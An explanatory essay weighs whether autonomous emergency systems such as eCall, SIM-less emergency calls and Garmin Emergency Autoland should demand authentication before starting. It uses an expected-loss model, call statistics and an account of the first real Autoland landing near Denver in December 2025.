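# Who may start an autonomous emergency system, and whether authentication should come first

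## Emergency systems, authentication and the two ways access can go wrong

An emergency system is equipment that acts to prevent or limit harm when normal operation has failed or the responsible person cannot act. Machines that can do serious harm often check who is giving the commands. In an emergency system, this check tends to block access when the machine is needed most, because the people who could pass it are absent or incapacitated. The pilot may have died, the plant operator may be unconscious, or the only nurse with a password may have gone home, leaving a passenger, a cleaner or a stranger at the controls.

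Systems differ widely in how they restrict who can start them. Any passenger may start Garmin's Autoland, which lands a small aircraft by itself. Some public defibrillators are in locked cabinets and others are in unlocked ones. Some nuclear weapons will not work without a code.

### The terms

An emergency system's *activation* is the act or event that starts it. A hotel sprinkler starts when heat breaks a small glass bulb in the sprinkler head. Other systems are started by a person, and some can start either way. For example, eCall, the emergency call that European cars can place automatically, starts after a crash or when someone presses a button in the vehicle, according to the ECC's *Study of issues related to calls to emergency services from devices* (2021), a report by a committee of European telecoms authorities. A system is *autonomous* if it can carry out its task after activation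 without further human commands, as an airbag does.

*Authentication* is a check that a person is who they claim to be, or holds a code, key or token that only authorised people have. Typing a PIN at a cash machine is a common example. Under *open activation*, anyone who can reach the control can start the system without such a check. Emergency exits work this way. The US workplace rules in OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes* require that employees be able to open an exit door from the inside "without keys, tools, or special knowledge".

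Access can go wrong in two ways. The first is a *lockout*, in which authentication delays or prevents a needed activation in a genuine emergency. For example, someone is bleeding, but the first-aid cupboard is locked and the manager who has the key is on holiday. Software can cause lockouts too. A common defence against password guessing is to block a user after too many wrong entries, but according to the security notes for PLCnext industrial controllers, this would also keep the real user out in an emergency.

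A *wrongful activation* happens by accident, mistake or malice when no emergency warrants it, such as when a phone in a pocket dials the emergency number. The European Emergency Number Association (EENA, 2020) sorts false emergency calls by cause, including equipment faults, misdialled numbers, requests for information and hoaxes. False calls can outnumber real ones. They made up 72% of all emergency calls in Portugal, according to a European Commission report reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)575* (2024).

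A *condition check* tests whether the situation calls for action, regardless of who is asking, as a smoke detector tests the air for smoke. A *cancellation window* is a delay between activation and action during which someone can call the system off, as when a returning householder turns off a burglar alarm before it sounds. *Break-glass access* overrides the normal rules immediately and leaves a record for later review. The name comes from a spare key kept behind a pane of glass, where a broken pane shows that someone has taken the key. A *latching* system stays activated until someone deliberately resets it, as a tripped circuit breaker does.

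A human is *in the loop* when an automated system needs their approval for each action, as when a bank customer confirms every payment. They are *on the loop* when they watch the system and can intervene, as a driver does with cruise control. They are *out of the loop* when the system acts without human involvement, as when a household fuse blows. *Accountability* is the duty to answer for an outcome, and only people and organisations can have it. If a smoke alarm has no battery, for example, the landlord may be accountable.

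### Four decisions that look like one

Whether a system should be "open" or "secure" is really four decisions: who may start it, what it checks first, who may stop it, and who is responsible for the result. An office fire alarm shows that these can be made separately. Anyone may pull the handle, and the alarm checks nothing before it sounds, but the owner often gives the reset key only to the building manager or the fire brigade. An employee who pulls the handle out of boredom is responsible for the evacuation, while the owner is responsible if the alarm fails to sound.

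The people allowed to start a system need not be the same people who are allowed to stop it or who are accountable for it. A designer could let only trained staff start the machine but let anyone stop it. If anyone may start it, a frightened ten-year-old could press the button, and few people would want to hold the child accountable for what the machine does next.

In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), who write from a Chinese security company, distinguish nine powers over a risky automated action, including the powers to propose it, approve it, command it, veto it, change the rules that govern it and control the record of what happened. By their test, a group of parties has real authority if it can make the action occur without anyone else's consent. Someone whose approval the procedure requires may lack that power, because another party downstream can still refuse.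 An administrator may have it without any formal right to it, by replacing a credential or switching off a check. In a model of a protocol from their own company, the ordinary route to an action needed five separately controlled parties, while a route that involved replacing a certificate needed only three.

That result matters for emergency design because an emergency override is an alternative route, and any assessment of the whole system's security has to include it. But Wu and colleagues mainly look for parties who can do too much. The designer of an emergency system must also ask what the people likely to be present can do when the operator is absent, and the worst answer is that no group of them can start anything.

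Designers should also consider what the system checks first, not only whether it requires authentication. Industrial plants have long used equipment that checks conditions without identifying a user. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the American standards institute NIST, describes safety instrumented systems, which read sensors, compare the readings with preset thresholds, and move valves or other actuators to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. These systems are often independent of the ordinary control system, so that a failure there does not disable them.

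### Comparing the expected losses

Suppose a designer must choose between leaving a system open and requiring authentication. Over a fixed period, people attempt W wrongful activations, each of which does harm H if it succeeds. Authentication blocks a share b of these attempts, so it prevents W·b·H of harm.

On the other side stand E genuine emergencies. In a share q of these, nobody present can authenticate, the system never starts, and the loss is L. In the remaining share, 1 − q, somebody can authenticate but loses time doing so, at an extra loss of D. Both L and D count only what a prompt activation would have prevented; harm that would have happened anyway is the same under either design and drops out. Authentication pays only when

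W·b·H > E·[q·L + (1 − q)·D]

This illustration uses invented figures for 1,000 system-years, such as 1,000 installations each watched for one year. There are 2 genuine emergencies (E = 2), and in half of them nobody present can authenticate (q = 0.5). If the system does not start, 3 people die (L = 3), and delay causes 0.3 deaths on average (D = 0.3). There are also 20 wrongful attempts (W = 20). Authentication stops 90% of them (b = 0.9), and each one that succeeds causes 0.01 deaths on average (H = 0.01).

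Authentication then costs 2 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 3.3 lives. It saves 20 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.18 lives. The lock kills about eighteen times as many people as it protects. The answer reverses once H exceeds 3.3 ÷ 18, or about 0.18 lives per wrongful activation. (That the saving and the break-even harm both come to 0.18 is a coincidence of the numbers.)

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

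| Change to the example | Lives authentication costs | Lives it saves | Break-even H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.30 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Better lock: b from 0.9 to 1 | 3.30 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Instant check: D from 0.3 to 0 | 3.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| More key-holders: q from 0.5 to 0.1 | 1.14 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Key-holder always present: q = 0 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Ten times the misuse: W from 20 to 200 | 3.30 | 1.80 | 0.02 |
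| Graver misuse: H from 0.01 to 1 | 3.30 | 18.00 | 0.18 |

Perfect authentication is hardly better than good authentication. It matters far more whether someone who can authenticate will be present, and how much harm a wrongful activation would do. In this example, authentication would still be the worse choice even if such a person were present at every emergency, because delay alone would cause 0.6 deaths; D would also have to fall below 0.09. H deserves the most attention because it varies far more than anything else in the formula, from almost zero for an unwanted siren to possibly millions of deaths for an unwanted missile launch. H is also an average, which rare disasters can dominate. If 999 out of 1,000 wrongful activations are harmless and the last one kills 200 people, H is 0.2, which is enough to make authentication the better choice in the example.

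The inputs also depend on one another. A stricter check raises b, but it tends to raise q and D too, because a longer code keeps out rescuers as well as intruders. Designers can easily overlook q. *e-SAFE* (2018), which presents a scheme for giving emergency staff access to a medical implant through the patient's own smartphone, treats the case of an unconscious patient with a lost phone as "beyond the scope".

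OSHA's exit rules are a practical counterpart. They let employers lock people in only at prisons and psychiatric institutions, and only if supervisors are on duty at all hours and there is a plan for getting everyone out in an emergency. OSHA therefore allows the lock where the employer has made q close to zero and, presumably, where an open door would do more harm than usual.

### Emergency calls, where someone has counted

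Emergency telephone lines are not autonomous, but they involve the same choice about whether to authenticate first, and public bodies have tried to count the errors. In the United States, a mobile phone with no service contract can still reach 911. This dates from 1996, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, ordered carriers to pass on wireless 911 calls without first validating the caller, according to its *911 Call-Forwarding Requirements for Non-Service-Initialized Phones* (2015). Validation at the time could mean asking for credit card details, and the commission feared that this would dangerously delay help or, in effect, deny it.

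Few of the resulting calls were genuine. In data from four states in late 2006, the genuine share ranged from under 1% to 3.5%. Tennessee counted 188 valid emergencies among more than 10,000 such calls over three months in 2008. North Carolina logged 159,129 such calls in one month that year and classed about 84% as non-emergencies and another 7% as malicious.

These shares alone don't justify authentication, because the formula also depends on how much harm each call does. If a check stopped every false call and every genuine call from these phones, it would be worthwhile only if the harm from the false calls (W·H) exceeded the harm from losing the genuine ones (E·L). Tennessee had at least 52 false calls for each real one, so a false call would have to do about a fiftieth of the harm of a lost genuine call. On North Carolina's figures the fraction is about a tenth. In Iceland it is about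 a ninth, since the ECC reports that 551 of 5,550 calls from phones without a SIM card in 2018 were legitimate. A typical misdial takes up only a moment of an operator's time, so it seems unlikely to reach any of these thresholds. However, some of the genuine callers would have found another phone, which reduces the harm done by the check, and a burst of hoaxes does more damage than the same number spread over a month. Tennessee reported that one child nearly immobilised a call centre in one night.

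Regulators looking at much the same evidence have disagreed about whether to allow emergency calls without a SIM. According to the ECC, 21 European countries allow them and 8 forbid them. Bulgaria, France, Germany and Switzerland banned them because of false and hoax calls. Another reason for bans was that people dialled the emergency number to test stolen or second-hand phones. Finland allows the calls and estimated that about 135,000 of them in 2018 were legitimate.

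In 2015 the FCC proposed to end the American duty. The slow validation methods were gone and cheap phone service was common, so fewer people would have to depend on a phone without a contract. In the terms used above, q had fallen. The National Emergency Number Association, which had earlier defended the duty, now thought that it did more harm than good. But the FCC's *Modernizing the 911 Framework* (2026), a draft notice from September, still lists the duty among wireless carriers' obligations.

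A narrower remedy was to block repeat callers' phones. California traced more than 77,000 calls to 266 such callers, an average of nearly 300 each. Blocking a few hundred handsets would remove much of that misuse without making everyone else pass a check. The FCC had said in 2002 that carriers could block such phones when a call centre asked, but public safety groups complained that the carriers declined, citing technical and legal worries.

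### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats W and b as fixed, but both can change as attackers adapt. An open control that nobody has abused may attract abuse once it becomes well known, and intruders learn the weak points of a lock that stops 90% of them today. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (Alnour, Nuseibeh and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2022 breach at Uber, where an attacker with a contractor's stolen password repeatedly sent approval requests until the contractor accepted one. Attackers may also want the side effects of an emergency response more than the response itself. For example, someone could fake a fire to enter restricted areas in the buildings described in *Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things* (2018), which unlock those areas in a fire so that firefighters can get in and residents can get out.

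The same work points out that if an attacker sets off the sirens several times in quick succession, the administrator may conclude that the system is faulty and switch it off. Every later emergency carries the full loss L, whoever is present, until someone switches the system on again. The formula counts the harm of each false alarm but leaves out the effect of false alarms on people's willingness to keep the system running.

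Harm to outsiders is also easy to miss. A hoax call can keep another caller waiting, and a passenger who starts an aircraft's landing system can put people on the ground at risk, though none of these outsiders has a say in the decision. A designer can include such losses in H but must remember to look for them, and the total alone doesn't show who bears them.

Genuine emergencies are rare. If they occur independently at the invented rate of 2 per 1,000 system-years, an owner who watches for 1,000 system-years has about a one-in-seven chance of seeing none. Lockouts may also leave less evidence than misuse. People complain about a siren at midnight, but there may be no record that a rescuer tried and failed to open a cabinet.

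Alnour and colleagues object more fundamentally to adding unlike losses together. They think the security risk that remains after authentication and the loss of useful function have no common scale. Their software therefore offers administrators a set of options, each with the smallest loss of function for a given level of risk, and leaves the choice to people who are accountable for it. Their objection is a fair criticism of any single formula. Counting every loss in lives works tolerably when both kinds of error kill people, but poorly when one kills people and the other exposes a medical record.

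### Designs between open and locked

Most practical designs try to reduce one kind of access failure without making the other worse. The cheapest is a button behind a lid or breakable cover. This guards against accidental presses and curious toddlers and takes only a second to open, but it does nothing against malice. Distance can also protect a control. NIST advises that identification and authentication should not hamper local emergency actions in industrial plants, and suggests fences, doors and other physical controls instead. For remote commands, it recommends authentication in systems where failure would have moderate or high impact. Someone sending a command over the internet has not passed through the physical controls that screen people at the panel.

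A condition check blocks wrongful activations no matter who attempts them, and it does not require an authorised person to be present. But if the sensor misreads a real emergency, the check will block everyone, including an expert who can see that the reading is wrong.

With a cancellation window, the system accepts the activation but gives people time to cancel it. This lowers W, or at least the number of activations that end in harm, but it delays the response to every genuine emergency and requires somebody who is able to cancel. A veto gives a particular person or device the power to refuse, with or without a time limit. Wu and colleagues point out that a boundary of this kind constrains an action only if every feasible route to the action passes through it.

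Break-glass access moves the check from before the action to after it. It suits hospitals, where most users are staff who could lose their jobs, but it deters misuse much less if the user is anonymous or does not expect a review. Designers can combine it with other limits. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes opening health records without the patient's consent only on verified evidence of an emergency, and then only the smallest relevant set of records, with an audit trail. Alnour and colleagues make a related proposal for a doctor who logs in from an ambulance with only a smartcard. Because extra authentication could delay care, their system keeps the login quick and restricts less urgent functions, such as managing appointments or printing reports. This restriction lowers H and barely changes D.

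eCall takes another middle course. The car first tries to authenticate itself to a mobile network, which lets the emergency centre ring back. If registration fails but a network is within reach, the car attempts the call anyway, though some countries and operators may not let it through.

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together. It raises b, because one intruder or rogue employee is no longer enough, but it also raises q. If each of two officers is unavailable in 10 emergencies out of 100, independently of the other, a rule that needs both fails in 19 out of 100, while a rule that needs one named officer fails in 10. The protection also depends on the two approvals being separate. Under the test Wu and colleagues propose, two approvals count as one if a single party can forge or replace both.

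## Garmin Emergency Autoland: a landing system any passenger can start

On 25 October 1999 a Learjet 35 crashed near Aberdeen, South Dakota, killing all six people aboard, including the golfer Payne Stewart. Its two pilots had not answered air traffic controllers for nearly four hours, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. Air Force pilots who flew alongside saw what looked like frost on the forward windshields. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), concluded that a loss of cabin pressure had incapacitated the crew. It could not determine why the pilots had not received the oxygen they needed to stay conscious.

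The crash directly inspired Garmin's Emergency Autoland (Autoland), which flies a small aircraft to an airport and lands it when the pilot cannot. Garmin makes cockpit electronics, and by about 2011 it had most of the parts, including navigation, a synthetic voice and a capable digital autopilot. Its engineers began flight tests in 2014 and made the first fully automatic landing in early 2016. In May 2020 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certified the system on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop.

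By mid-2024, more than 800 new aircraft of six types had Autoland, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety notice *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024). By October 2026 the total was above 2,500, across more than 15 models, according to *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026). Nearly 250 of those were older aircraft retrofitted with the system. The first buyers were mostly owners who flew their expensive turboprops and jets without a second pilot. If such a pilot falls ill, the passengers have no fallback without Autoland, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026). Cirrus brought the system to piston aircraft in 2025, and in February 2026 the HondaJet Elite II became the first twin-engine jet to have it.

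Autoland has been installed far more often than it has been used. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counts one recorded real-world activation, a landing near Denver in December 2025 with two conscious pilots aboard. By that count, no passenger had yet used the button to save a flight after its pilot collapsed, so the argument for letting passengers press it rests on reasoning and test flights.

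### Three routes to activation

The simplest way to start Autoland is with a button that anyone aboard can press. It is on the ceiling between the two front seats in the Cirrus jet and at the top centre of the instrument panel in the M600, according to Franklin's *Emergency Autoland* (2021), an article for the European regulator EASA. *The Garmin Autoland Activation Sequence*, in Plane & Pilot, describes the switch as guarded and framed in red. It requires no code, and the avionics don't check whether the pilot is unwell, so a child playing with the button can start the system just as a passenger in a real emergency can.

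Autoland can also start on its own. No cockpit sensor can diagnose a stroke, so the system relies on how the aircraft is flying and whether the pilot is making any inputs. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, it detects erratic flying, steadies the aircraft, checks whether the pilot responds, and activates if there is no input. The Civil Aviation Authority also lists pilot inactivity as a trigger. The aircraft's manufacturer sets the time limit for inactivity and can choose different limits for day and night, according to IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a working paper from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations. A pilot who is inactive but not incapacitated sees a message on the display and presses a key to dismiss it.

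A pressurised aircraft with Autoland must also have Emergency Descent Mode, an autopilot function that brings the aircraft down to thicker air if the cabin loses pressure. By default, it turns the aircraft 90 degrees to the left and descends to 15,000 feet, though manufacturers can change both settings. One purpose of the descent is to help pilots who have passed out from lack of oxygen, since they may recover at a lower altitude. If they do not, Autoland activates.

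The American and British notices differ on what happens at the end of that descent. The FAA says the system checks whether the pilot responds and activates Autoland only if there is no input. The Civil Aviation Authority says Autoland activates once the aircraft reaches the set altitude, unless someone has deactivated the descent mode. Like the FAA notice, Twin & Turbine (2019), a magazine for pilots of such aircraft, describes a prompt, as does IFATCA.

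The difference between the two notices matters only if the pilot is conscious. A pilot who is busy and has just put on an oxygen mask needs to know whether answering a prompt is enough to prevent Autoland or whether the descent mode itself has to go off. Both notices may be describing the same behaviour, because according to the British one a pilot has two minutes to cancel after an automatic activation, and cancelling is a response. The FAA's text covers only the three aircraft types certified in 2020, and later ones may behave differently.

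According to Twin & Turbine, when a pilot stops answering prompts, the aircraft first begins an emergency descent and then prompts the pilot again. On those aircraft, inactivity would lead to Autoland through the descent, which would explain why the FAA does not list inactivity as a separate trigger.

### Calling it off

Autoland allows time to cancel before it takes over the flying. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, this window lasts 0 to 10 seconds after a button press, depending on the aircraft, and two minutes after an automatic activation. The longer window makes sense because a button press means someone already thinks something is wrong, whereas sensors may start the system when nobody does, and a pilot who was only distracted needs time to notice. Two extra minutes also make little difference on a flight that has to continue to an airport anyway.

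One press of the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or the "AP" key on the autopilot panel stops Autoland at any point in the flight, even after the window ends. Autoland is therefore not latching, and a pilot who faints, comes round and feels well enough to land can take the aircraft back.

Neither control checks who presses it. Garmin (2020) describes cancellation as something a pilot does, but a passenger in the front seat can reach the same buttons. If someone disconnects Autoland by accident, the display shows how to restart it, so the designers evidently expected such mistakes.

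### From activation to engine shutdown

Once activated, the system sets the transponder, which identifies the aircraft on radar, to 7700, the general emergency code. It broadcasts a Mayday on the frequency the pilot was last using and notifies Garmin by satellite. Then, unless high ground or an obstacle is close, the aircraft flies straight and level for 25 seconds. The FAA says this gives controllers time to move other traffic out of the way.

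During this time the software picks an airport. It searches within 200 nautical miles, or within the range of the remaining fuel if that is shorter, and ranks the candidates by factors such as runway length, distance, terrain, wind and rain. The runway must have a published satellite-guided approach. Airports with a control tower rank above those without. The system is unlikely to choose government airfields, airports that handle more than 15 million passengers a year, or airports with an unusually steep approach, such as London City. If nothing suitable is in range, the aircraft keeps flying, and may climb, while the software keeps searching.

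A second broadcast gives the aircraft's position, the chosen airport and runway, and the minutes to landing. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), a notice to controllers, includes a sample message from an aircraft 13 minutes from landing. The system sends further messages every five minutes on 121.5 MHz, the international emergency frequency. The script is fixed, so these messages include the words "pilot incapacitation" whatever the pilot's condition. Within 12 miles of the airport, the system switches to the local frequency and repeats its message every 90 seconds.

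The route to the final approach fix, the point where the last descent to the runway begins, stays at least 1,000 feet above the ground and obstacles. An aircraft that arrives there too high or too fast circles in a holding pattern until it is low and slow enough to continue. An automatic throttle controls engine power, and the system extends the landing gear and flaps. The autopilot uses satellite positioning and a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, to determine when to raise the nose for touchdown. The system then brakes to a stop on the runway centreline and, on most models, shuts down the engine. The screens show passengers how to undo their belts and open the door, while the system announces by radio that a disabled aircraft is on the runway.

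If Autoland loses the satellite signal, the aircraft flies straight on and does not try to land until the signal returns. Mechanical trouble, empty fuel tanks or a passenger's foot on a rudder pedal may stop the system from working altogether.

### Limits that fall on other people

Unlike a human pilot, Autoland cannot detect other traffic or give way to it. It also does not change its route on a controller's instructions, and calls to the aircraft may go unanswered.

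Autoland also ignores instructions from TCAS, the last line of defence against a mid-air collision. TCAS, which many aircraft carry, detects a converging aircraft and issues an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have it, the two sets coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The Civil Aviation Authority states that because Autoland will not respond, the equipment in the other aircraft may have to reverse its own instruction. The FAA likewise says that Autoland and TCAS are not linked. IFATCA claims in one sentence of a conference paper that the aircraft can comply, but the two regulators' notices to pilots and controllers are better authority.

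Autoland also puts people outside the aircraft at risk on the runway. It cannot detect a mowing crew or a parked truck there, and it will not go around (break off the approach and climb away) if something is blocking the runway. It may land against the direction of other traffic. Early versions could not read official notices of runway closures. Newer versions can, but some aircraft lack the update and might still choose a closed runway. After landing, the aircraft stays where it stopped, and nobody else can use that runway until someone moves it.

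A student pilot in the circuit at the chosen airport has no say in the activation and gets perhaps ten minutes' warning, if anyone hears the broadcast. IFATCA notes that in many sectors controllers are not required or not able to listen to the emergency frequency. It also notes that these broadcasts have no international standard phraseology, and that nobody has settled who is responsible for keeping other aircraft clear while the system follows a path it has selected itself. IFATCA argues that controllers should not be held responsible for a collision risk created by a system they were not trained to handle.

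Researchers also have not settled how much room the aircraft needs. In European research on airliners with incapacitated crews, one simulation team closed the runway to other traffic when the aircraft was 25 nautical miles out, and another suggested 50. Either distance would close a busy runway for a considerable time.

In a genuine emergency, though, Autoland probably still makes people outside the aircraft safer. Without it, an aircraft like Stewart's flies on with nobody in control and could come down anywhere. Autoland announces where and when it will land, and its preference for smaller airports limits how many people the landing can endanger. A wrongful activation, however, exposes people to risks that a fit pilot would not have posed. Any case for authentication on Autoland would have to rest on those risks.

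### What a code would add

In a single-pilot aircraft, the pilot is the person most likely to know a code but is incapacitated in these emergencies. The share of emergencies in which nobody on board can authenticate, q in the earlier formula, would therefore be close to 1. A second pilot does not fully solve the problem, because a loss of cabin pressure can incapacitate both pilots at once, as happened on Stewart's Learjet and on Helios Airways Flight 522, an airliner that crashed in Greece in 2005.

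The owner could tell every passenger the code before take-off. That would lower q, although frightened passengers would still have to remember the code. But the code would then block almost no wrongful attempts, because only people in the cabin can reach the button and they would all know the code.

Suppose, for illustration, that each genuine emergency in which Autoland fails to start kills three people, and that one wrongful activation in 1,000 kills one person, on the ground or in another aircraft. Even a perfect code, known only to the pilot, would prevent more deaths than it caused only if it stopped more than 3,000 wrongful activations for every genuine emergency. If wrongful activations were ten times as deadly, it would still need to stop more than 300.

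Accidental pressing is the easiest threat to deal with, and its consequences are a false Mayday and some embarrassment. The guard protects the button from a stray elbow. If someone presses it by mistake, a fit pilot is usually within reach of the cancel controls and is unlikely to miss the complete change in the displays. The cancellation window gives the pilot up to ten seconds to undo the error before the aircraft does anything. On aircraft without that window, the pilot normally has the 25 seconds of level flight. Plane & Pilot advises turning the system off and letting the controllers know.

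A passenger who panics in turbulence and presses the button beside a healthy pilot causes no more trouble than an accidental press. The danger comes when the pilot really is unconscious and the frightened passenger, after correctly pressing the button, sees the yoke moving by itself and grabs it. Requiring a code to activate the system would not prevent this, because the system is already active by then.

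Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that one of the biggest worries was "frantic passengers trying to do things they shouldn't do". Garmin designed a touchscreen through which passengers could talk to controllers, partly to keep their hands away from the flight controls and the disconnect button. Within 15 seconds of activation, a moving map, the name of the destination and the time of arrival replace the instruments. The dials carry plain labels such as "speed" and "altitude". A message tells passengers to keep their hands and feet away from the controls. According to Plane & Pilot, the message is also meant to reassure them that they don't have to help fly the aircraft.

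Franklin explains that passengers must keep their hands off the controls because the controls need to move freely, and he urges pilots to brief passengers on this before the flight. He also points out that a passenger needs a headset and a front seat to use the radio. The interface works best for people who have had a minute's preparation on the ground, but an owner taking friends to lunch may not brief them.

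Lack of oxygen can leave a pilot confused but confident, a case that neither a screen nor a code would settle. If a passenger notices the slurred speech and presses the button, the pilot may insist that everything is fine and press disconnect. Both can keep pressing, and Autoland gives control to whoever pressed last, which in practice favours the person holding the yoke. The automatic triggers help only if the pilot's flying deteriorates or the pilot stops responding. Removing the pilot's power to cancel would solve this problem but create a worse one, because a healthy pilot could then not stop a wrongful activation.

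A malicious passenger gains little from pressing the Autoland button. They cannot choose the airport, and the pilot can cancel with one press. If they have already overpowered the pilot, an automatic landing is close to the best outcome for everyone else aboard. Someone could use Autoland to disrupt an airport with a false Mayday, but they would still be in the disabled aircraft on the runway when the emergency services arrived. An attacker who wanted the aircraft to crash would want to stop Autoland rather than start it, and the controls for stopping it have no lock either.

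The button's position inside the cabin is another safeguard, which a code would only duplicate. Only someone aboard can press the button, and the aircraft usually carries just a few people, whom the pilot knows. The cabin door restricts access to the button, like the fences that NIST recommends around emergency controls in industrial plants.

### Wrongful activations so far

There seems to be no public record of a passenger starting Autoland by mistake or from malice, but the system has started when it should not have. On 14 September 2024, an unknown object struck a Cirrus Vision Jet on its approach to Austin, Texas, and Autoland activated without a command soon afterwards, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2024). AVweb's *Mystery In-Flight Strike Leads To Autoland Activation* reports that the system activated twice and the pilot cancelled it each time.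 Each activation lasted about ten seconds, according to preliminary data that IFATCA cites. The pilot, who was alone, then landed normally and was unhurt. The NTSB and the manufacturer were still investigating the cause that autumn.

Daleo's count of one doesn't include this incident, presumably because it leaves out activations that a pilot cancelled at once. The incident is mildly reassuring about a pilot's ability to cancel an activation, but it has no bearing on passengers. Authentication on the button could not have blocked this kind of wrongful activation, because nobody pressed the button.

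No passenger is reported to have activated Autoland wrongly, and the fleet figures allow a rough estimate of how high the rate of such cases could be. If the fleet grew steadily from nothing in May 2020 to 800 in mid-2024, and then to 2,500 in October 2026, it had accumulated about 5,000 aircraft-years. If passengers wrongly activated Autoland 0.6 times per 1,000 aircraft-years on average, three cases would be expected by now, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. The true rate is therefore probably lower, provided that every case became public.

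That proviso matters because an owner who cancels an accidental activation within five seconds has little reason to tell a journalist. Garmin should know more than anyone, because the system notifies the company by satellite when it activates. Walsh's report of Garmin's October 2026 announcement gives the number of aircraft but not the number of cancelled activations. Publishing that second figure would do more to settle the question of accidental presses than arguments about guards and delays.

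### More buttons

Manufacturers have so far moved towards easier access. *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Epic Aircraft announced FAA certification of Autoland for its E1000 AX, a single-engine turboprop with activation buttons at several points in the cabin. Epic's chief executive, Doug King, said that no other aircraft offers this and that it puts the system "within easy reach of passengers" (Ryan, 2026, *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*).

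The change deals with the problem that some passengers are allowed to start Autoland but may be unable to reach the button when the only one is in the cockpit. A passenger in the back row may have to unbuckle and lean past an unconscious pilot to press it, perhaps while the aircraft is rolling. An elderly or injured passenger may not be able to do this at all.

More buttons also mean more chances for a wrongful press, and some are now where the pilot cannot easily see who is touching them. The cancel controls remain at the front, so a conscious pilot can still cancel the system. A correct press from the back raises a harder problem, because the large displays are at the front. On Franklin's account of the earlier aircraft, so are the seats from which a passenger can use the radio. Someone who starts Autoland from the rear of the cabin may have only the synthetic voice for guidance, and may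 therefore have a good reason to climb forward towards the controls that Garmin wants passengers to leave alone.

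## The first emergency use of Autoland: conscious pilots and who answers

On 20 December 2025, Garmin's Autoland system landed a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop registered as N479BR, near Denver with two healthy pilots in the cockpit. Garmin confirmed that this was the first time the system had run from start to finish in a real emergency. The company had designed Autoland for incapacitated pilots and had given much less thought to what happens when pilots are able to fly but choose to leave the system in control.

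### The flight

The aircraft dated from 1984. Blackhawk Aerospace, which modifies King Airs, had fitted it with Autoland in the February before the emergency, according to King Air magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. On the day of the emergency, it left Aspen, Colorado, at 1:43 p.m. with no passengers because its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, was repositioning it. It was bound for Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, less than an hour away, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over (Updated With Operator Statement)*.

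As the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure. At 25,000 feet, a person without extra oxygen typically has three to five minutes of useful consciousness, according to BGS's *Autoland in Practice*, a blog post from a pilot training school. The operator says both pilots put on their oxygen masks immediately. Emergency Descent Mode engaged, and Autoland followed automatically, without anyone pressing the button.

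The pilots could have stopped Autoland during the two-minute cancellation window or at any time afterwards. If the system first checked for a response, as the FAA describes, the crew ignored or missed the prompt. The pilots had not spoken publicly by January 2026, when The Air Current published the fullest account of the flight.

The aircraft levelled off at 18,000 feet and headed northeast across the mountains. At 2:05 p.m. it was about 25 nautical miles from the airport, and the tower was telling other aircraft to stay away, according to *King Air autolands in Colorado*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. About five minutes later, a synthetic voice on the tower's frequency announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. The FAA puts the landing at about 2:20, roughly ten minutes earlier than forecast, so either the forecast or one of the published times is wrong.

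The announcement of incapacitation was wrong too, and the crew could not correct it on the tower's frequency. While Autoland is running, people on board can transmit only on the emergency frequency, according to the Civil Aviation Authority. In AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*, Ryan Barstad, a corporate pilot who had just taken off nearby, says he heard someone on that frequency report a loss of cabin pressure and that the person sounded as if they were wearing an oxygen mask. Another pilot recorded one of the crew explaining that they could talk only on that frequency. The tower treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, and about a minute before touchdown the controller cleared it, "if you can hear me", to land on any runway.

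Autoland landed the aircraft, braked to a stop on the runway and shut down the engines. Two people with backpacks climbed out while the propellers were still turning and spoke to a firefighter. Neither needed treatment. Controllers told other pilots that the airport was closed, probably for at least 30 to 60 minutes. The next day the King Air flew on to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet, low enough to fly without a pressurized cabin.

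The false message spread from the radio to early news reports, which described a rescued pilot. In April 2026, four months after the operator corrected the story, IFATCA told its annual conference that autonomous emergency features had already saved lives "in several instances". It cited only an early news story about N479BR.

### Why the crew left it on

Buffalo River's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said in a statement that the pilots left Autoland engaged because the aircraft was in cloud and icing over mountains, nobody knew why the cabin had lost pressure, and Garmin's emergency systems had a "binary (all-or-nothing) function". The pilots monitored Autoland and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

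The complaint that Autoland is all-or-nothing is strongest when applied to the radio. A conscious pilot who wants to tell the tower "we are both fine" has to give up the automatic landing to do it, even though letting the pilot change frequency would not have altered the flight path. The complaint is weaker when applied to flying the aircraft, because the King Air also had an ordinary autopilot, which a crew can command one function at a time, and nothing in the statement suggests that it had failed. The pilots could have cancelled Autoland, engaged the autopilot and flown to the same airport while talking to controllers normally, though this would have given them more to do while they were wearing masks and dealing with an unexplained fault.

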